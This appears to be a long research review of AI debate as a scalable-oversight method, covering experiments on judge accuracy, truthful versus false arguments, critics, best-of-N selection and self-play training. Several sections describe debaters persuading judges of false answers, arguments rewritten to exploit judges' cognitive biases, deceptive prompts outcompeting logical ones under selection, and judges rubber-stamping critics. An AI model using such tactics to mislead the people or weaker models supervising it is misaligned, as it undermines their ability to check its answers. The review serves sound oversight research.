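Human persuaders provide another check because they have had no honesty training. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered quiz questions while chatting with a persuader who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money for success. Quiz takers followed them 85 percent of the time when they argued for the correct answer and 35 percent of the time when they argued for an incorrect one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet,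 the figures were 89 and 46 percent. The gap was 50 percentage points for people and 43 for the model, so a gap of this kind does not require honesty training.

The quiz takers already knew some of the answers and would have chosen them without a persuader. That alone would make persuaders win more often when they argued for the correct answer. Prior knowledge can't explain the result with model judges on *QuALITY*, because the unaided model judge was right only 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

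### Does truth have an advantage without verified quotations?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled for what the listener already thought. Participants answered two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an adviser instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the last conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. In three of the four experiments, that answer was right about half the time, so participants started out disagreeing with the adviser whether its claim was true or false. Each participant heard from only one persuader, which is closer to consultancy than to debate, and nobody verified any evidence.

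In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded people 76 percent of the time when its answer was true and 82 percent when it was false, a difference that chance could easily explain. The second experiment also found no advantage for true answers in the last conversation. Both experiments used the questions participants were least confident about.

A gap between true and false answers appeared when participants were about 90 percent confident. GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time with true answers and 63 percent with false ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones.

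The gap between true and false answers also seems to depend on discussion. In another experiment, among people who never learned the correct answers, a model's success rate was 81 percent with true answers and 48 percent with false ones when it could discuss them. When it could only state an answer without giving reasons, the rates were 25 percent for true answers and 32 percent for false ones.

These results suggest that truth helps a persuader only when the listener has something to check the argument against. A confident listener may know enough physics to notice a bad step. The *QuALITY* judges did not know the story, but they could check the arguments against verified quotations. A listener with neither relevant knowledge nor quotations can find a fluent argument for a false answer just as persuasive as one for the correct answer.

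### The objection to the abstract

In an online discussion of the paper by Khan and colleagues, one reader objected that the abstract overstated the result by claiming that debate consistently helped models and people answer questions. The reader wanted the abstract to specify that the result was on *QuALITY*, with debaters that had more information than otherwise similar judges, and the main text to mention the failures on other tasks.

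The paper's appendix reports that when GPT-4 was both debater and judge, and no text was hidden from the judge, debate was less accurate than simpler ways of prompting the model on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Debates between GPT-4 models also did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on tasks such as MMLU. On a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

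The authors replied that they had tried to be accurate and concise, agreed that *QuALITY* was a narrow test, and said they would add caveats. The published abstract now names the task. Another reader objected that "leads to more truthful answers" in the title sounds like a general law, and that "led" would have described what happened.

The objection was fair, because the experiments show only that debate can pass information from models that have it to a judge who lacks it. Debate was originally meant to make up for a judge's weaker reasoning, and the appendix tests that came closest to this found no benefit. The reader suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough, so these failures may also be out of date.

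### Debates about what a model believes

The hypothesis that lies are hard to tell applies to a debater with a false answer only if the debater believes the answer is false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured what models believed before the debates began. They used questions without a ground truth, so that only belief could distinguish the two sides.

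Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to continue the work. Four models answered each question five times: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers counted each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They also reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which no model changed its answer, so "belief" here means a stance that a model gives consistently. They call the method relatively weak.

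The four models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended the stance they believed, in both debate and consultancy.

Stronger debaters had wider gaps between their two ratings in Khan and colleagues' study, but not consistently in this one. In a version where the debaters took turns, the gap between believed and disbelieved stances was small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest, and larger for the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had almost the same rating when each defended what it believed, and o3's overall lead came from how well it defended stances it did not hold.

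Carro and colleagues also compared single arguments outside the debates. They gave GPT-5-chat two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the stance the model believed and one for the opposite stance, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

Models won more debates when they argued for the side they believed, but their arguments were rated higher when they argued for the side they didn't believe. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt that findings about human liars apply to models.

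The judge may simply have shared the debaters' beliefs. In the simultaneous debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question and picked the same stance 84.5 percent of the time on average, regardless of who defended it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. Most chat models would also give the same answer to many of the dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications to impress a client. If the judge already agreed with the debaters, the side they believed could win even with weaker arguments.

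The study did not measure the judge's prior beliefs, so this remains a conjecture. The same group measured them in a later study with an answer key, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Human judges' accuracy rose from 41 percent before a debate to 58 percent after it, so debate can overcome a judge's initial opinion. The results for model judges were mixed.

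The 2025 study also casts doubt on the idea that debaters will be honest if they can choose their side. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's, the model often chose to defend the judge's view. Without such a description, it rarely abandoned its own. A debater's choice of side is therefore weak evidence of what it believes if it knows the judge's views.

### Why belief and truth have to be separated

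On *QuALITY*, a capable debater usually believes the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct answer 92.5 percent of the time when it could read the story. Khan and colleagues did not compare debates in which the debater believed the correct answer with debates in which it believed a wrong one, so their results cannot show whether the advantage came from arguing the correct answer or from arguing the answer the debater believed.

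A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose truth has no effect at all, and the judge sides with whatever the debaters believe in 80 percent of debates. Both debaters are copies of one model, so they believe the same thing. If the model understands 92.5 percent of the stories correctly, judge accuracy is:

0.925 × 0.80 + 0.075 × 0.20 = 0.755

That is about the accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured. With a weaker model that understands only 70 percent of the stories, judge accuracy would be 62 percent. Accuracy would rise with the debaters' ability, as it did in the experiment, even though arguing the correct answer had never in itself helped a debater win.

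The difference would show on questions the model gets wrong, which are also where supervisors most need help. If the advantage comes from truth, the judge can still reach the right answer when both debaters are mistaken. If it comes from belief, the judge will pick the wrong answer in 80 percent of those debates, and a confident verdict will only repeat the models' error.

Jones and colleagues have data that separate the two, but only for people. Their human advisers answered each question themselves before they were given a side to argue. The figures measure how often the advisers changed the listener's mind in the last conversation.

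| The adviser argued for | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Their own initial answer | 56% | 43% |
| The opposite of their initial answer | 74% | 26% |

Advisers had no overall advantage when they argued for their own answer (50 against 48 percent), but they did when they argued for the true one. They were more successful with false answers they had chosen themselves than with false answers they had not, as one would expect if sincere mistakes are more convincing than lies. But they were also more successful in arguing for the true answer when they had initially chosen a wrong one, which a simple effect of belief would not predict. The table covers only 123 conversations, and the interaction between belief and truth was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.051).

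In the corresponding experiment with models, researchers would sort the *QuALITY* debates by whether the debater would have chosen the correct answer when given the story. A strong model would misunderstand few questions, so the experiment would need many stories or a harder task.

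## Does the advantage of the correct side hold with other tasks and debaters?

In most experiments on other tasks, debaters also won more often when arguing for the correct answer. But the debates made the judge more accurate in only some of these experiments, depending on what the judge lacked. In the *QuALITY* experiments, the judge lacked the text that the questions were about, while in others it lacked a tool, such as a calculator, or the ability to solve the problem alone.

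### Human debaters and GPT-4 debaters

Michael and colleagues kept the *QuALITY* task and varied the debaters. In 2023 they recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In other sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, but the judges were always human.

| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
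|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

When people argued, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04), but when GPT-4 argued, there was no detectable difference. The correct side still had an advantage in the GPT-4 debates. Judges were 78 percent accurate, which by the formula given earlier means a truth advantage of 56 percentage points, compared with 68 for the human debaters. Debate lost its lead over consultancy partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers. GPT-4 consultants with a false answer convinced the judge 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for human consultants.

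GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3 percent for people. Judges rated it lower than people at responding to its opponent.

Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who gave both answers 50 percent and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings, so by this measure they did better than stopping immediately only in the human debates.

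Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilled debaters make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Their comparison doesn't isolate skill, because people and GPT-4 also differ in other ways, and the team introduced consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters partway through data collection. But Khan and colleagues later found both trends among models, which suggests that the 2023 result reflected GPT-4's skill and prompting more than a lasting limit on model debaters.

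Even the human debaters could have done better. In 46 percent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had missed useful evidence. But more skill would also help the other side, and Michael and colleagues could not rule out that there were dishonest strategies their debaters had failed to find.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a text. One was *QuALITY*, another had questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third had very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation of the answer as the text. Five tasks had no hidden text: exam questions, common misconceptions, logic puzzles, grade-school maths, and the hard science questions without the explanation.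 The ninth task combined text and images.

The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. Newer models have long since surpassed all four. Debate beat consultancy overall, but its advantage over an unaided judge depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate against the unaided judge, hidden text | Debate against the unaided judge, no hidden text |
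|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, there was no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative for tasks without a hidden text. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they had no knowledge that it lacked. With the middle judges, debate had a small benefit or none.

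In tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text, so debate recovered only part of the withheld information.

To see why judges failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, all without a hidden text. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer chose a reading that supported it. A false answer can therefore win even when it is easy to refute, if the judge does not recognise the refutation.

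They suspect that developers' training methods favour answering questions directly, so a model may be worse at judging a debate than its general ability suggests. If so, training models to judge could improve these results.

Kenton and colleagues also sorted their debates by which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro would itself have chosen, which is close to the test described above for separating belief from truth. The model would have chosen correctly on 88 percent of questions with a hidden text, 84 percent of those without one, and 71 percent of those with images. Judges were more accurate when the model's own choice was correct. This is consistent with debaters arguing better for what they believe, but a model's mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where the judge would do worse anyway, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of belief.

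When a consultant chose its own answer, the judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In a debate, where an opponent argued against the model's choice, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

### Why ratings tracked accuracy mainly with a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues then asked whether stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts. They rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4 sampling. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 debates between these debaters, split equally among the tasks. Each debate had only opening arguments.

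They fitted the ratings by maximum likelihood and used 500 instead of 400 in the Elo formula. With 500, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 61 percent instead of 64.

All five debaters had a higher rating when arguing the correct side. On tasks with a hidden text, judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating, and the gap between ratings on the correct and incorrect sides seemed to widen slightly. On tasks without one, the debaters' overall ratings were closer together, judge accuracy varied less, and the gap showed no clear trend.

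Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when they cannot get the information elsewhere. An extreme example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose a judge knows the answer to 85 percent of questions, gets the rest wrong, and ignores the debaters. Every debater then wins 85 percent of the time on the correct side and 15 percent on the incorrect side. The truth advantage is 70 percentage points, but all debaters have the same overall rating, and the judge is 85 percent accurate whoever debates.

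Real judges do not ignore the debaters completely, but the results look somewhat like what we would see if they did. The correct side's advantage was especially clear on the tasks without a hidden text, where the debaters' ratings differed least. This advantage is therefore weak evidence that debate brings out the truth unless the judge is much more accurate after the debate than without it. Judges improve that much on *QuALITY*, but they may not on exam questions.

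The lack of a trend is also only weak evidence against debate. The 512 debates averaged only about 57 per task, split among ten pairings. Because the debaters gave only opening arguments, their ratings did not reflect how well they could refute an opponent. However, best-of-4 sampling raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly improving judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mildly negative sign for training debaters to win.

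### Grade-school maths, with and without a calculator

In 2024, other researchers looked for the same link in grade-school maths, using models prompted but not trained to debate. They took 100 word problems from the GSM8K collection and generated a wrong answer with a worked solution for each. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in single-round debates before four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the unaided judge. More persuasive debaters, as measured by Elo ratings, did not make the judge more accurate.

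Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did find a link in 2025. In their debates, agents with a higher expected agent score also had a larger agent score difference, meaning they gained more by arguing for the true answer. This study also used 100 GSM8K problems and a shared code repository. The judge was GPT-4o-mini without a calculator. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

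The calculator may explain the contrast. A debater that can compute reliably can offer calculations to a judge that cannot, much as a debater with a story can offer quotations from it. If the calculator is the reason, the link should be weaker among debaters without one, but there were only three of those, too few to test this.

The measures also differed. A debater can earn a high Elo rating against other models whether or not the judge is accurate. As explained earlier, the two agent scores are partly linked by definition in simultaneous self-play, which may account for part of the 2025 result. The same link appeared when the judge read a single argument with no opponent, so it was not specific to debate. It did not appear in consultancy, where the judge could question the agent. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate.

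Chance is another possible explanation, because with five data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and these five debaters were variants of only three models. The 2024 experiments had more debaters but a different source of noise, since some judges seemed to favour models from their own family. For example, both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, and neither Llama judge did. If ratings partly reflect this preference, they will correlate less closely with accuracy.

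Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe their experiment as small and demonstrative. Its result is a reason to keep looking for the link in mathematics, but it does not outweigh the earlier null results.

### Critics that choose whether to disagree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used much stronger models and harder problems. The tasks were competitive programming, the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and olympiad mathematics. The judge could see everything the debaters saw, so its only disadvantage was that it was less capable.

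They also changed the rules so that one model, the proposer, writes its own solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The two may then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the matching version of consultancy, a consultant writes a solution and explains it without a critic. In another baseline, the judge sees only the solution.

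Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The table gives the results from the June 2026 version of the paper. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

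| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (not significant) |
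| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (not significant) |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases, mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions. Showing the judge only the solution (the "solution only" column) is often a harder baseline, and debate clearly beat it in only four cases. In maths with gpt-oss, debate did no better than this baseline, and it beat consultancy because the consultant's explanations had made the judge worse.

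The rebuttals added almost nothing. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the more capable pairings scored about the same as with the full debate. In maths with the smallest judge, the score was higher without rebuttals (0.625 against 0.575). Extra rounds may matter more in other settings. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that they helped more when the researchers weakened the judge.

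According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

They tested the condition about relative ability by using a judge as large as the debaters in the code debates of the larger Qwen pairing. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely changed (0.833 to 0.837). Debate's lead shrank to about a quarter of its original size because the stronger judge could find more of the errors on its own.

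Two programming problems illustrate the difference between checking and summarising. In one, the proposer's program had to build a tree with certain properties, but it failed to recognise some inputs for which no such tree exists. Without a critic, the Qwen judge tried the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic argued that the program's test was too permissive, the judge constructed a new input, traced the program on it and found that the program failed. In the other, the program gave the wrong output for the input 0. The critic pointed to that input, but the gpt-oss judge approved the program, wrongly claiming that it treated 0 as a special case.

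In another model's review of such transcripts, the judges in the successful code and logic pairings had done their own checking in 78 to 100 percent of their correct verdicts. On code, the gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent without a critic but only 16 to 31 percent with one. The smallest judge showed a similar drop. In both of these pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so it is unclear from these results which condition matters more.

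Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. It fell from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pairing. Part of each drop must come from harder problems, on which critics are more often wrong. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion much of the time, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

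Their accuracy figures support this. In the larger Qwen pairing's code debates, the critic classified 89 percent of solutions correctly and the judge 88 percent. In the Gemini pairing's logic debates, the figures were 91 and 92 percent. A judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. So the critic's success with the judge is evidence of truth only to the extent that the critic is reliable, and it provides little protection when the critic is wrong.

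### Disputes over macro-F1 and over the word "debate"

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly, because it gives higher scores to judges who split their verdicts evenly between "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. Both are right half the time, but the judge who says "correct" half the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the one who says it 90 percent of the time has a macro-F1 of about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to agree, it could score worse than debate even if neither method helped.

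Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy has the opposite problem here, because their stronger proposers were right 55 to 78 percent of the time, so a judge that approved everything could seem fairly accurate. They accepted that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge says "correct", and calculated how much of the gap between debate and consultancy this could explain. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, judges that answered at random but said "correct" as often as the real ones would have scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That gap is 0.011, compared with an actual gap of 0.141.

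They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the judge's accuracy on correct solutions plus its accuracy on incorrect ones, minus one. J is zero for any judge that guesses, no matter how often it answers "correct". Debate still beat consultancy in the same five cases.

The gains are therefore real, but their size depends on the measure. With the larger Qwen pairing on maths, macro-F1 rose by 0.155, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Giving correct and incorrect solutions equal weight raises the accuracy gain to 6.3 points.

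The commenter also objected that the protocol was not adversarial debate and sounded more like a grading system with extra steps. Researchers want to know whether a judge can cope with a capable model that is trying to mislead it, but in this protocol neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is false. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol was collaborative, and they plan to train models under adversarial rules as well.

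Measuring the advantage of the correct side requires assigning sides, but in this study the critic chooses its own. If it usually wins when it is right, that may be because it chose well, rather than because the truth was easier to defend. The study does show that a second opinion from a more capable model can help a judge reject wrong solutions, even when nothing is hidden from the judge.

### When a win carried information about the truth

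A win was informative when the debaters knew something the judge did not and could show it in a form that the judge could check and did check, such as a quotation from a story or an input that makes a program fail. If the judge was as capable as the debaters, or too weak to follow them, the verdict usually added little to what the judge would have concluded alone.

Judges can lack information even when no document is hidden from them. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debate made non-expert human judges more accurate, while consultancy left their accuracy about the same (51 percent before and 49 percent after).

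Model judges answered most questions correctly even before the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a change just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts after the debates were still mostly right, although the debates had, if anything, made them less reliable.

Experiments in which both debaters defend their own answers come closer to how people might use debate in practice. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) had two expert models argue only for answers they believed, and found that this beat single-expert baselines on six tasks. The result shows the value of hearing a second expert, but it doesn't show how well a judge can tell which expert is right when both are sincere.

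In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers, at least one of them correct. Each model defended its own answer before a weaker judge. Because neither had been assigned a false answer to defend, the correct side could not benefit from an opponent's reluctance to lie.

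Judges were right 49.2 percent of the time, about what a coin toss would achieve, so a win in these debates was no evidence that the answer was true. In the human debates on *QuALITY*, judges were right 84 percent of the time, so a winning answer was about five times as likely to be true as false.

The questions were unusually hard because Jiang and colleagues kept only those on which capable models disagreed, but these are also the questions people would most want debated. Judge accuracy rose to 62.1 percent when the models could instead look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers. The models often had a better chance of settling the question themselves than the judge had of choosing between them.

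## What happens when debaters are selected or trained to win?

Most of the debaters described so far were existing models following a prompt. Among such models, those that win more often also tend to read and reason better, so higher win rates can go together with more accurate verdicts. This may no longer hold once developers select or train debaters to win, because a debater can then win more often either by finding better evidence or by learning what sways the judge, whether or not the evidence is good. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for the general problem that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

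### How the same win rate can mean different things

Suppose X wins 60 percent of its debates against Y when it argues the correct side (c) and 40 percent when it argues the incorrect side (i). Its developers then train X to win and leave Y unchanged. The table shows three hypothetical results.

| | c | i | X's win rate | Judge accuracy | Chance that X's answer is true if X wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
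| Before training | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| c rises faster | 85% | 45% | 65% | 70% | 65% |
| c and i rise equally | 75% | 55% | 65% | 60% | 58% |
| i rises faster | 70% | 60% | 65% | 55% | 54% |

In all three cases, training gives X a win rate of 65 percent and an Elo lead of 108 points over Y. The judge becomes more accurate only if c rises faster than i.

Which case occurs depends on what X learns. Finding better quotations should mostly help the correct side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that a simple tactic such as repetition may work equally well for true and false answers, and rewarding it would then not make the judge more accurate. A tactic that makes weak evidence look strong could help the incorrect side more.

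Human judges respond to such tactics. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models write debates about detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias in human judgement. They did this equally often for the correct and the incorrect side. Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the effect is the same on both sides, c and i each rise by 8.6 points and judge accuracy does not change.

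The opponent's text did not change in these debates, so the opponent could not respond to the new arguments. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and had not backfired with any of them. The 8.6 points are therefore a poor estimate for ordinary debates. But selecting debates that sway model judges is a mild form of optimisation, and here the selected debates also swayed people.

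Judge accuracy in self-play can fail to show that a debater has become better at winning. If a tactic adds the same number of Elo points to a debater's rating when it argues for the correct answer as when it argues for the incorrect one, the debater would beat older debaters more often, but the judge would be no more accurate in debates between two copies of it.

### Keeping the solutions that the judge prefers

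The mildest form of pressure is best-of-N, which raised judge accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates and lowered it in their consultancies. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment applied it to debates between a proposer and a critic in which, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic always has to attack the solution. A proposer can win more of these debates simply by being right more often. If a share s of its solutions is correct, and the judge approves correct solutions with probability c and wrong ones with probability i, then:

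proposer's win rate = s × c + (1 − s) × i

A rise in the win rate is good news if it comes from s, and bad news if it comes from i.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether the solution was correct by answering "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" was the proposer's score. With all the scores in hand, the researchers could calculate the effect of best-of-N without sampling again. Let r be a solution's rank by score, from 1 (lowest) to 50 (highest). The chance that best-of-N picks it is:

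(r/50)^N − ((r − 1)/50)^N

This is the chance that all sampled solutions rank at r or below, minus the chance that all rank below r. The top solution's chance of being selected grows from 2 percent at N = 1 to 18 percent at N = 10 and 33 percent at N = 20. With the ranking reversed, the same formula describes a critic that picks the most damaging critiques.

On ten programming questions, stronger selection without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the share of correct solutions. The judge's favourites were more often wrong than the average solution. When the judge also read a critique, this effect disappeared, the proposer won less often, and its selected solutions were more often correct. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further.

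The pattern depended on the task. On ARC-AGI grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, a critic helped but a rebuttal hurt. The main experiment had only 28 questions, which the researchers chose because Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved them at most 60 percent of the time. They found similar trends on 30 questions chosen more randomly.

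A judge can reach the correct verdict after reading a faulty argument, as one of the programming questions shows. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours the true average is 5, but the proposer's formula gave 6. One critique also calculated 6, by mistake, and so found no error in this case. After reading it, the judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being correct. After reading another critique, which gave the answer as 4, the judge put the chance at zero. That critique was right that the formula failed, but its own figure was wrong, and a judge that answers in one word has little opportunity to notice such a mistake.

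Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference to accuracy. A follow-up analysis suggested that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. In this experiment, debate helped because the judge heard critiques, and there was little sign that the critiques also had to be selected for winning.

Best-of-N is a limited test of this, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. Unlike training, it can only choose among arguments that the model already produces, and it starts afresh with each question, so it cannot discover a trick that works on all of them.

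### Breeding prompts for persuasion or for truth

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) selected instructions for debaters, rather than single arguments, over 20 generations. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as logic, emotional appeal and deception. Qwen 2.5 models followed these prompts in debates on *QuALITY* questions, with a Qwen 2.5 model as judge. In each generation, the researchers dropped the worst half of the prompts in each family, and a model wrote variations on the rest.

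The researchers ran this process with two different goals. In one version, a prompt's Elo rating depended on how often it won. In the other, they rated pairs of prompts by how often the judge picked the true answer, adjusted for each question's difficulty. They meant to keep everything else about the debates the same.

The main result is that selection for persuasion gave a smaller generalisation gap than selection for truth in 10 of 12 comparisons. This gap is accuracy on the questions used for selection minus accuracy on new ones. The difference was largest with the smallest model and three questions, where the gap was −2.3 percentage points for persuasion and 11.7 for truth. With the same model and 100 questions, the gaps were −0.4 and 0.2.

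The near-zero gap is weaker support for selecting for persuasion than it seems. Such a gap is expected because this selection never uses the answer key, so it has little opportunity to fit the answers to particular questions. Accuracy on new questions is stronger evidence, and Reedi and colleagues report that selecting for persuasion often matched or beat selecting for truth on that measure.

The researchers also found a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions. But the pool included a family of inept prompts that they had bred to lose. Including very bad debaters makes the correlation look stronger, so it is weak evidence about whether the best debaters differ in how well they inform the judge.

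In one run with the smallest model, logical prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two. Early selection can help the judge by removing incompetence, but later gains have to come from something else. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception.

### Training debaters by self-play

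Arnesen and colleagues trained the model itself to win debates. An earlier attempt at Anthropic in 2023 had trained debaters on *QuALITY* without making the judge significantly more accurate. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on transcripts of earlier debates. The model then debated copies of itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in the debater's answer after each. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the more successful speech more likely in future.

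The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts so that its stated confidence would match its accuracy. They computed the debaters' rewards without an answer key, so any increase in accuracy would be a by-product of learning to win.

Over training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain (p < 10⁻⁶). When the researchers trained consultants in a similar way, the judge accepted their answers 50 percent of the time instead of 36, but its accuracy showed no clear trend.

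Converting both debate results to the Elo scale shows that the debater improved almost as much at defending false answers as at defending true ones. The rise in win rate corresponds to about 260 points. Average judge accuracy was 77 percent, so suppose it rose from 75 to 79 percent. The gap between the debater's correct-side and incorrect-side ratings would then have widened by about 40 points, which means it gained roughly 280 points on the correct side and 240 on the incorrect side.

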